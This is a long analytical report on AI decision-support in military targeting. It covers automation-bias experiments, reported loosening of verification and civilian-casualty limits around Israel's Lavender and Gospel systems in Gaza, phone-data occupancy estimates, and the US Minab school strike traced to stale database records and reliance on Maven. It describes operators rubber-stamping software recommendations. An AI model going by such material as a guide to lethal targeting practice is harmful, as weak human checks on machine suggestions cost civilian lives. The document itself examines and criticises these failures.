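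Participants in both tasks gave their own answer before they received advice. In a target centre, analysts usually see the software's suggestion first, because it is the reason they open the file, so they have no earlier judgement to defend. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much analysts defer to the software.

The advice in the laboratory was also wrong about half the time, whereas Lavender's reported error rate was 10%. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has accepted 50 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

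None of these experiments measured errors of omission. If software fails to mark an entry in a target bank as out of date, for example, a reviewer gets no prompt to recheck it. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem it calls the "triage trap". In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system has already narrowed the options before the commander sees them, so even a very sceptical commander can't question what it left out.

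### "Accept, accept, accept"

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes a US Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

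According to Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. If each target took 30 minutes to check, 5,000 would take 2,500 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for more than 300 analysts. She thinks people are losing the ability to cross-check what the system gives them. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

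The story concerns one man and doesn't show how often the recommendations he accepted were wrong. It is also unclear what his click did. Quick acceptance might be harmless if the click only moved a vehicle onto a list for someone else to examine, but it could be dangerous if later reviewers assumed he had checked the vehicle, because they would treat his approval as a human judgement when he had added almost nothing to the machine's.

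Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That could be true of every strike and still show little about how much checking was done, because each of the targeter's clicks was also a human decision.

### Training, experience and explanations

Those who think the bias is manageable point to the West Point results. Defense One (2026) wrote that the academy's teaching on AI "seemed to work", because cadets knew more about AI than the public and made fewer errors. But Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training was the cause. The cadets were also better at the task before any advice arrived, scoring 77% in practice rounds against the civilians' 52%, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. In the adjusted comparison, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores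 predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets were harder to mislead, perhaps because of military training in general or the kind of person who goes to West Point.

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) also recommends practical guidance and training to help people assess algorithms' outputs critically. Training would presumably help most if it showed analysts examples of mistakes made by the system they use.

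Experience with AI could make people more careful or less. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that people who know a lot about AI rely on it less than those who know a little. But people can also grow less careful after long experience with a system that is usually right, as may have happened to Manson's targeter.

The evidence on explanations is stronger because it comes from an experiment with military personnel. Israeli participants who received more detailed information no longer preferred the human source. A reader of the paper, commenting on the Schneier on Security post, wrote that the added detail was three points of source data. According to the abstract, explanations also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But being more willing to accept the software's advice is an improvement only when the advice is right. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations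 that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's answer, or showing it only if they ask for it. In an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals, such measures reduced excessive trust in the machine, but they take time. An analyst who has to form an independent view of every file saves little time by also having the software's answer. If forming that view takes 30 minutes a file, 200 recommendations a day require 100 hours of work.

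## Reported changes to the checking rules in the Gaza war

In October 2023, Israeli commanders wanted new targets faster than analysts could check them under the old rules. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation, reported that the air force got through much of its prepared bank within days, according to 11 officers and officials. The bank listed hundreds of militants and places. The air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, so even a bank of 900 entries would have covered only a quarter of them. (The two counts may not match exactly, because one entry could contain several targets.)

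The bank also ran low because commanders had changed what they wanted to attack. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military's leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to strike the lowest-ranking fighters, as well as the senior commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers targeted in earlier campaigns. Lookouts also counted as targets, and so did money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. In previous wars, according to +972 Magazine, only a few dozen senior operatives were "human targets", people whom the military might bomb at home. For each one, officers had to establish his rank, find his house and learn when he was in it. Now the military wanted to target tens of thousands of people, most of whom it had never tracked.

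The Israeli military reportedly used the Gospel to refill its target bank and Lavender to suggest people to target. Five officers told Kingsley that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets every day. A few elite units still had time to look for senior leaders. Most others, especially those in infantry divisions preparing to invade, had very little time, which may explain why soldiers from different units describe such different rules.

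### From two pieces of intelligence to none

The best-known change, which two people described to The Washington Post, cut the human-derived intelligence required to corroborate a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier told the newspaper that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that, at certain times, the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

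Assume that Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, as +972's sources said. Assume also that each further piece of evidence is independent, confirms 90% of real fighters and wrongly confirms 10% of civilians. (Those two rates are invented.)

| Confirmations required | Fighters who pass | Civilians who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 26,973 | 37 |
| One | 29,970 | 370 |
| None | 33,300 | 3,700 |

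Dropping the second confirmation adds about nine fighters for every civilian, while dropping the last one adds only one fighter for every civilian (3,330 of each). On these assumptions, going from one piece of evidence to none does far more damage than going from two to one. One person who worked with Lavender made the same distinction, telling the Post that halving the work was "okay, because it's war" and objecting only to cutting all of it.

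+972 Magazine gives a similar account of the male-only check. B., the senior officer, said that staff at first checked the machine's output for mistakes, but once they saw that it was usually right, they only listened for a male voice. According to the magazine, the army approved this general reliance on Lavender about two weeks into the war, whereas the Post's sources said the military cut the requirement from two pieces to one at the outset. The military may have loosened the rule in steps, or the two groups of sources may have served in different places.

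Kingsley's findings suggest that the army probably had no single verification practice. At least eight officers said that the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Some units confirmed that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed by Lavender was enough. Six officers said that the databases sometimes held outdated information, so a listing that was once correct could be wrong by the time an analyst relied on it.

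### How many civilians a strike could endanger

The order of 7 October also set how many civilians an officer could knowingly put at risk. Kingsley and his colleagues reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers who knew their content. They describe four levels of permitted risk, from no civilians to 20, and say the highest became the standard that afternoon.

| Date | Reported limit |
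|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none, sometimes up to five, rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 in each strike, on a mid-ranking officer's authority |
| 8 October | Up to 500 a day across all strikes |
| 10 October | No daily limit |
| 5 November | Special permission to endanger more than ten when attacking a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
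| Late January 2024 | Special permission to endanger more than ten in nearly all strikes, except on the most senior Hamas commanders |

Other sources give somewhat different numbers. Two of +972's officers put the limit on civilian deaths for a junior militant at 15 and 20. B. said it was 15 in the first week and later rose again after dropping to five, which made attacks very difficult because families were at home. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, told The Washington Post it was about 15. Mimran, the former legal adviser, said that in 2014 the military had accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The accounts agree on the direction and rough size of the change.

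The limits for senior commanders were much higher. Four officers told Kingsley that generals, or sometimes political leaders, occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. For comparison, +972's article cites Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State. He said an attack expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command, and that the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero.

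A senior Israeli officer told the Times that the leadership believed the country faced an existential threat. Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, and an attack from Lebanon seemed possible. According to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, the officer said the military needed to carry out thousands of strikes quickly, so senior commanders had to delegate authority they normally kept. Military officials called the daily limit of 500 a precaution to restrain the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at West Point, said officers might have read it as a quota.

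A limit of 20 expected civilian deaths can determine who must approve a strike, so that a mid-ranking officer decides up to 20 and a general decides above it, while both must still weigh the harm against the value of the target. Alternatively, it can replace that weighing, so that any strike within the limit goes ahead. The law of armed conflict allows only the first use, because a lookout and a rocket factory don't offer the same military advantage. +972's sources described the second use. A., an officer in a target operations room, said that "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice. The military says it assesses every strike individually. Records of officers rejecting strikes on minor targets with, for example, 12 expected deaths would support the military's account.

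The same order made warnings optional. Before Israel attacked the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, in 2014, it telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small projectile on the roof, and everyone got out. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before bombing the house he was visiting. According to his brother, the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his family.

### Estimating who was inside

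A limit on civilian deaths depends on an estimate of how many civilians are in the building. One soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had orders to use a software program for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program used phones connecting to a nearby mast to count the people in a district, then divided that count by the number estimated to live there. It showed the result as a traffic light, with green meaning that a building was at most 25% occupied. Staff could then pass a green building to a commander, who decided whether to bomb it.

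Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that the military routinely used a similar model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels, and assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. +972's sources described the same method. If half the people in a neighbourhood had left, the military counted five people in a house that normally held ten.

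Some evidence comes from the Israeli military's own website rather than soldiers' memories. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data on 620 blocks in the source code of the military's evacuation website, where the military had apparently left it by mistake. The data included each block's population, civilian movements, whether Israeli troops were present, and a running total of attacks. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm what the military used the data for.

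A hypothetical district illustrates how the estimate goes wrong. It has 500 adults with a phone each and 500 children with none, which is close to Gaza's prewar ratio of about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions to some 2.3 million people. Families leave until 200 adults and 200 children remain. The true occupancy is then 40%, so the district should not be marked green.

| Calculation | All phones working | 40% of phones off |
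|---|---|---|
| Phones divided by all pre-war residents | 20%, green | 12%, green |
| Phones divided by pre-war phones | 40%, not green | 24%, green |

The first row follows the Post's description literally. The software counts the children as residents but can't count them as present, so the district turns green even when every phone works. The second row is closer to Kingsley's description. Comparing phones with phones removes the error caused by children, as long as families with and without children leave at the same rate. It doesn't correct for phones that are off, and many people could not charge theirs after Israel cut the power lines.

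Suppose 20 people lived in a house in this district before the war. If the house emptied at the same rate as the district, eight would still be there, but the worst of the four estimates gives 2.4. (One of +972's sources recalled figures that were not whole numbers.) Under a limit of five, an officer using that estimate would approve a strike that the limit should have stopped. The colour also shows only a proportion, so a block of flats that once held 200 people would be green with 50 inside.

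People don't spread out evenly either. On 16 November 2023, Israel hit a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City while attacking what it said was a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war, but two survivors said 52 people were sheltering in it that day, and counted at least 42 dead. Kingsley calculated that the model's estimate for the house would have been only a handful of people, because most of the neighbourhood had left. The phone network had also failed several hours before the strike.

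Officers knew of better methods. They sometimes listened through a target's own phone to find out who was near him, or tried to trace the phones of a building's other known residents. Tracing could take more than an hour and also missed phones that were off. At an hour and a half per building, ten officers could have traced the residents of 50 buildings in a working day. The soldier who spoke to the Post thought staff might once have phoned people to see if they were at home.

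The estimates could also be out of date by the time of the strike. Eight officers said that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the military tried to kill a money changer seven hours after last checking where he was. He had left, and the bombs killed two women. According to 11 officers, staff rarely tried to count the civilian dead after a strike. Without those counts, the military could not tell how inaccurate its model was. +972's sources said that when the targets were junior militants, they often didn't know whether the target himself had died.

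### The military's answer

The IDF denies permitting any of this. Under its published procedure, no tool may be the sole basis for a target, and staff must assess every strike individually. It told The Guardian that it estimates civilian harm with "a variety of assessment methods" and aims for the most accurate figure the circumstances allow. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

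In its statement to the Times, the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said that they remained lawful and that this war was hardly comparable to any other. It told The Guardian that its legal policy had not changed. The two statements can both be true, because the second is about who counts as a lawful target.

Much of the remaining disagreement involves *written rules*, *authorised exceptions* and *breaches*. A written rule is what the standing procedure requires. An authorised exception is a looser instruction from someone with the power to give it, perhaps for a few weeks. A breach occurs when staff do less than the instruction in force requires. The military mostly describes its written rules, while the soldiers mostly describe what they did.

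| Reported change | Evidence | What it appears to be | The military's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces of intelligence become one | Two people (The Washington Post) | Authorised exception | Nothing specific in the article |
| No corroboration of Lavender | One soldier (The Washington Post); three officers, for some units (Kingsley); officers interviewed by +972 Magazine | Disputed | Never policy; superiors would have overruled the analyst |
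| Only the target's sex checked | One person (The Washington Post); B. and others (+972 Magazine) | Authorised exception, if they are right that nothing more was required | An analyst must always examine the target independently |
| Up to 20 civilians in a strike | A written order, verified with officers (Kingsley); two officers (+972 Magazine) | Authorised exception | Rules changed, but every strike is assessed individually |
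| Occupancy taken from phone data | One soldier, for about 50 buildings (The Washington Post); 17 people, for the general model (Kingsley); data from Human Rights Watch | Authorised method | Did not address the model |
| Estimates not rechecked before a strike | Kingsley, who reports that the air force was supposed to recheck | Breach | Procedures require feasible precautions |

The casualty limit and the phone model have the strongest evidence. A written order and a partial admission support the casualty limit, and many witnesses and a set of data support the phone model. The cut from two pieces of intelligence to one has only two anonymous sources, and neither the Post nor anyone else has published the instruction. More witnesses say that some soldiers used no corroboration, but they disagree about whether this was allowed. The soldier who spoke to the Post mentions poor training, which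 suggests a breach, while the officers who spoke to +972 say that the army gave them sweeping approval. If a superior would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone, somebody should be able to give examples.

Cox, the former American military lawyer, warned in his comment on Elliott's article that anonymous sources may be biased or know only part of the story, and urged scholars to treat such reporting with extreme caution. The objection has some force here because the investigations are not fully independent. More than a dozen people spoke to the Post, more than 100 to the Times and six to +972, but some may have spoken to two or all three. Sources may, however, have had a legal reason to stay anonymous. The Post noted that Israeli soldiers commit a crime if they describe military technology without permission. RUSI concluded that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the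 military opens its systems to inspection.

An analyst can breach an internal rule without breaking the law of armed conflict, for instance by relying on one excellent source when the procedure requires two. An exception to the rules can also be unlawful even if a commander authorised it.

### What the software did and what commanders chose

Commanders raised the casualty limit on the first afternoon of the war, before the target bank had run low. They could have done this without software, using paper files. They also chose to attack low-ranking fighters, stop giving most warnings and let mid-ranking officers approve the strikes.

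Under a per-strike limit, the number of civilians who may be put at risk is the limit multiplied by the number of strikes. With a limit of 20, strikes on 50 senior operatives expose at most 1,000 civilians, while strikes on 10,000 low-ranking fighters expose up to 200,000. The daily limit of 500 would have stopped the bombing after 25 strikes at the full 20, but that daily limit lasted two days. After that, the total risk depended heavily on the length of the list, and Israel could hardly have compiled a list of tens of thousands of junior fighters by hand within weeks. Automation was probably necessary for striking junior fighters on that scale, though it was not the reason for doing so.

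Software also let junior officers make very large decisions. One of +972 Magazine's sources said he once, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked targets to their homes, because the number of attacks had fallen. Under the old procedure, adding a single name had taken lengthy work. The tracking tools made men easiest to find in their family homes, and A. gave this as a reason for bombing them there. But someone senior had decided that an officer of that rank could add names, and that it was acceptable to attack a foot soldier in a house full of relatives.

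The occupancy model's errors can similarly be separated from the decision to use it. The errors came from its design and from missing data, and someone calculating by hand could have made them too. Commanders chose to keep using the model. Two senior American officials told Kingsley that their special operations command repeatedly warned the Israelis about it from November 2023. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use drones to look for civilians, but internal assessments recorded little or no response for at least several weeks.

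Elliott suggests that the military built the tools to help analysts and then, in the shock of October, used them as a "digital check-in-the-box" for strikes it already wanted to make. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, gives the software a larger role, arguing that it produced targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The two explanations are fairly compatible. An officer who only wanted a reason to strike would find a score and a file more useful than a hunch, and so would anyone who later had to defend the strike.

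### Inquiries, and the later wars

By the end of 2024, a panel appointed by the Israeli chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes. Only two officers, who had overseen a drone strike on foreign aid workers, were known to have lost their posts over the air campaign, and nobody had been charged. According to the Post, one question in South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice is whether software made crucial decisions about what to bomb.

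In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The analysis adds no new testimony about how staff checked the system's results.

Israeli officers have confirmed that they used AI against Iran. The colonel who leads Matzpen, a military data unit, told The Jerusalem Post that AI had played a central part in setting priorities for attack plans, as the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in *이스라엘 “AI로 이란 목표물 공습”*. He said work that used to take days took hours or minutes. In the reported remarks, he did not say how many sources a target needed or how many civilian deaths commanders would accept.

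Critics have made stronger claims on weaker evidence. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) quotes Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, who said that Israel appeared to be using AI in Iran without any human oversight. He inferred this from what was bombed, citing as an example a park in Tehran called Police Park, which has nothing to do with the police. A program that searched for police buildings by name could make that mistake, but so could a hurried analyst.

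The most striking figure for Lebanon comes from a weak source, *850,000 Marked*, published by the Hezbollah-aligned outlet Al-Ahed News. It describes a slide that an executive of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems showed in London. The slide attributed 850,000 "real-time intel targets" on all fronts between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly 1,000 a day, and more than 46,000 real-time strikes to the army's digital command system. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, said there was "no way" to assess 1,000 targets a day properly for civilian harm. Elbit later said that the figure reflected processed operational data rather than actual targets. If so, the same lorry might be counted many times, and most of the 850,000 would never have reached an officer for approval.

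## When an entry is out of date: the strike on the school in Minab

The American strike on a school in Minab began with an old entry that had once been correct, whereas many of the disputed strikes in Gaza began with new suggestions that analysts had little time to check. Intelligence staff had most of a decade to update the Minab entry, and at least one analyst noticed that the site had changed.

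*Re-validation* means checking an existing entry again because time has passed, or because the site or person may have changed. Analysts look for fresh evidence of what the place is now, and an authorised officer decides again whether it is a lawful and useful target. This is necessary because an entry can become wrong while its record still looks complete. If the army leaves the invented warehouse, every field in its record stays filled in. The age of the photographs doesn't show that the army has left, because many warehouses it still uses also have old photographs.

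Rare changes add up over the years. Suppose that a bank holds 1,000 sites and 1% of them change use each year (an invented rate). About ten entries would be wrong a year after analysts checked them all, and about 96 would be wrong after ten years. Most of those errors would only waste a missile on an empty building, but if one in 20 of the changed sites is now a school, a clinic or a home, about five strikes would hit civilians. An officer who rereads the old files and renews the approvals wouldn't reduce that number, because the evidence would still be ten years old.

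American rules give two reasons to recheck an entry: its intelligence has passed the command's age limit, or somebody has observed a significant change in what the site does. At Minab, an analyst observed such a change and commanders reportedly received warnings that their intelligence was old, but neither led anyone to correct the entry.

### How part of a naval base became a school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Those buildings were a lawful target. A satellite picture from 2013 shows the school building as part of the same compound. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the navy's buildings and it had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

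According to Just Security, workers in those years also took down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the walls and entrances were finished in about 2017 and describes a 2018 picture showing a football pitch, play markings and rows where pupils lined up for assembly. The school had also been online for years, so an analyst could have discovered what the building was without secret intelligence.

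In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site and wrote remarks about them in a digital tool that had no connection to the main target database, so the remarks would not have appeared in the official record. It is unclear whether the analyst also sent the change request needed to correct that record.

Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If so, the reviewers may have confirmed only that the file was in order.

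The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. Imagery from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground, which were already visible in 2018. If the reported age is right and the imagery was sharp enough, reviewers could have caught the mistake without newer imagery, by asking whether the building still belonged to the base.

### The warnings before the first strikes

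In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack on Iran. American officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that this demand shortened the time for finalising targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Revolutionary Guards' naval division was high on Central Command's list. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

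The New York Times (2026) reported that Central Command officers created the coordinates for the school strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources for The Washington Post (2026) also pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The missiles hit the building that the officers had selected, and neither account suggests otherwise.

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of the CNN report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency, describes alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform that told users to reverify such information. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and analysts had not finished updating it. They dealt with mobile and higher-threat sites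 first, which left fixed sites such as the one in Minab largely unverified.

That order makes sense if the concern is missing the target, since launchers, unlike buildings, can move. But it left the sites that were easiest to check until last, even though their use could have changed.

Two of CNN's three sources said that commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the school strike. A later CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeated the claim. Several other news organisations also carried it, but they relied on CNN and so do not independently confirm it. A White House official told CNN that the investigation was continuing and that "the United States does not target civilians". Central Command declined to discuss the matter.

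Summaries of CNN's report differ on what the commanders saw. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes warnings that flagged some target records as outdated. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* describes messages telling senior officials that the intelligence behind the target list needed to be "re-vetted". None of the reported warnings identified the building as a school. If a warning was attached to the Minab record, whoever approved the strike had a specific reason to check that site. A general message about a long list would have given them much less reason to suspect a problem there. Even a warning on the record might not have stood out if hundreds of other old entries had the same one.

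If another check took an analyst 30 minutes per site, to compare the site's record with a recent satellite picture and look up the address on a public map, checking 1,000 fixed sites would take 500 hours, or one working week for 13 analysts. Checking 3,000 sites in a week would take 38 analysts. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and some sites would take much longer. Analysts busy tracking launchers might not have been available, and the order to attack left little time. Commanders could still have held back the buildings that nobody had checked. They would have lost some surprise, since people and equipment might leave a base after the first bombs fell, but the buildings would still have been there the next day.

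It is also unclear whether the intelligence agencies vetted the Minab entry. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but commanders can choose whether to request formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this step for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, according to The Decoder. Vetting might not have saved the school, since the Defense Intelligence Agency might have endorsed its own classification. But the agency that analyses imagery would have had a chance to notice the playground.

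### How many missiles, and how many dead

Missiles hit the school during lessons on Saturday 28 February. Just Security reports that three struck the compound between about 10:00 and 10:45, when between 170 and 264 pupils were present. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called parents to collect them. The second hit that room, and the third probably landed nearby.

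Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an interview about an investigation by Drop Site News, refers to at least two direct hits. The counts could be compatible if the third missile landed outside the school's grounds.

Sources also disagree about the time between the hits. Witnesses told Drop Site News that a second explosion followed quickly, but *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, gives an interval of 40 minutes without naming a source. Forty minutes might have been long enough for someone to look at the first impact and call off the next missile. The principal's calls suggest that at least a few minutes passed. Just Security wants investigators to establish whether anyone reassessed the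 target between launches.

The death tolls also vary. The most detailed comes from the prosecutor in Minab, who gave what he called a final count in early April. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Of the pupils, he counted 73 boys and 47 girls, although news reports usually describe the school as a girls' school.

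| Who made the count | Reported by | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab | DeCamp | 156, including the unborn child | 120 pupils |
| Drop Site News | WBOI | At least 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Just Security | Just Security | At least 165 | No separate figure |
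| Iranian state media | Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The three counts of 156 may all come from the prosecutor, so they may not be independent. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported 182 dead in March. The prosecutor's count is still the best supported, because he said who the dead were and gave his count after the state media's figure was already circulating. But he is an official of the country under attack, and a full list of names would be stronger evidence.

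There is much less doubt about who fired. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. Munitions experts found that the fragments in photographs were consistent with a Tomahawk, and the investigative group Bellingcat found a video of one hitting the naval site next door. President Trump first blamed Iran, later said he wasn't certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to the American television station KTNV. In July he suggested, without evidence, that the images of missile fragments could be "AI generated".

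### What part Maven played

The Minab site was still classified as military when staff entered it into the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs. The system recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Its high priority is unsurprising, since planners wanted to hit Revolutionary Guard naval sites and the record listed it as one.

Officials who worked on the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company isn't responsible for the data in the system or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible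 for data quality, and that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise.

Both sides could be right. Three different kinds of failure are possible, and the evidence for them is unequal:

| Failure | What it would mean at Minab | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Database error | The official record still classed the school as part of the base | Strong: officials' accounts of the inquiry, plus satellite pictures of the change |
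| Misplaced reliance | Staff left out a check because they thought Maven was making it | Officials' statements about some staff, with no numbers and no clear link to whoever handled this target |
| Software error | Maven altered correct data, or had a working check for old intelligence that failed | None so far |

The database error was enough to put the school on a target list. Planners working on paper from the same record could have selected it too, much as staff selected the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 without machine learning. Nobody caught the error afterwards, and the reason may have been that users wrongly relied on Maven to check for it. That could have happened even if Maven worked exactly as designed. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven previously had no equivalent check.

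Palantir's answer covers contractual responsibility and software faults, but not whether Maven's display made old and new intelligence look equally reliable. A screen that shows a ten-year-old classification in the same format as yesterday's drone footage can mislead a hurried user even if every item on it matches the database. Just Security similarly warns that such a tool may give an old error a "false aura of analytical confidence". It is not known whether that happened at Minab.

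CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If the software already showed warnings about old records, the staff who expected them were right, and the failure lay with the commanders who went ahead. But the alerts CNN described were in a "target-development platform" that the summaries don't identify as Maven. The staff may have expected a warning in one program that appeared only in another. Or junior staff may have relied on the software while their superiors overrode its warnings. The Pentagon could settle this by publishing what each program displayed for the Minab record, and to whom.

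Speed may have contributed in another way. Staff used to spend hours drawing up a list of proposed targets, and with Maven much of that work took several minutes. Someone who spent longer with the file might have questioned whether the building was still military. But staff used part of those hours to judge how each target served the operation, not to check whether it was still military, and earlier reviewers had missed the change even when no war was imminent.

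The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it doesn't connect Claude to the Minab entry. According to Just Security, American officials have said an AI geospatial tool is unlikely to have caused the original mistake. That is consistent with an error that dates from the building's conversion, years before the war.

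### The old database and its late replacement

The main target database behind the strike was the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which the Defense Intelligence Agency manages. The Pentagon built it in the 1980s, and it still depends heavily on manual data entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An analyst can therefore record a correct observation in one place while targeting staff work from an outdated description in another, as happened with the 2019 remarks.

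There were signs of trouble before Minab. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old. According to The Decoder, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020, a year after the analyst's remarks and about six years before the strike. The audit didn't concern Minab in particular, but it makes it harder for the Pentagon to present the weakness as a surprise.

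The agency is supposed to replace MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, which would automate much of the updating. The replacement is years behind schedule. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, an agency spokesperson didn't address them directly and referred to the thoroughness of its analysts' work.

An automated database would have helped only if its developers had connected it to the tool that held the analyst's remarks, or to another source showing the school. Moving the old entry into a new system would have copied the mistake. Straight Arrow News reports that the old intelligence came from both MIDB and MARS, so MARS, the newer system, evidently contained outdated records too. When software finds a conflict, such as a remark that a base has become a school while the official record still lists a base, an analyst still has to look at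 the evidence and change the record.

There may not have been enough people to do that. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades in which the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs, but he still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. A shortage of specialists explains why old records pile up, but a commander who knows about the shortage can strike fewer of the sites in those records.

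### Ten people reduced to one

Central Command's civilian-harm staff might also have asked about the building. The Biden administration had expanded the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff after an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. About 200 people across the Pentagon once worked on reducing civilian harm. They mapped where civilians lived and worked, assessed who was likely to be present, and suggested ways to attack with less risk to them.

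Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut these teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few posts, according to ProPublica reporting cited by Straight Arrow News. No one from the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. A larger team would therefore have made no difference to this target unless commanders had also consulted it.

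Such a review had become routine, though it was not mandatory. At 30 minutes per site, ten people could have looked at 1,000 sites in a little over six working days, while one person would have needed about 62. Properly studying the civilians around a site would have taken longer than 30 minutes, so even the full team would probably have had to choose which targets to examine.

Its main advantage would have been that it started with the town's schools and clinics, whereas a targeteer starts with a record of a naval base and asks whether to strike it. Someone mapping civilian life in Minab might have found the school on a public map without opening the old record. That would have been the kind of independent evidence that mattered at Belgrade. The officials were not sure that a review would have raised questions about the site.

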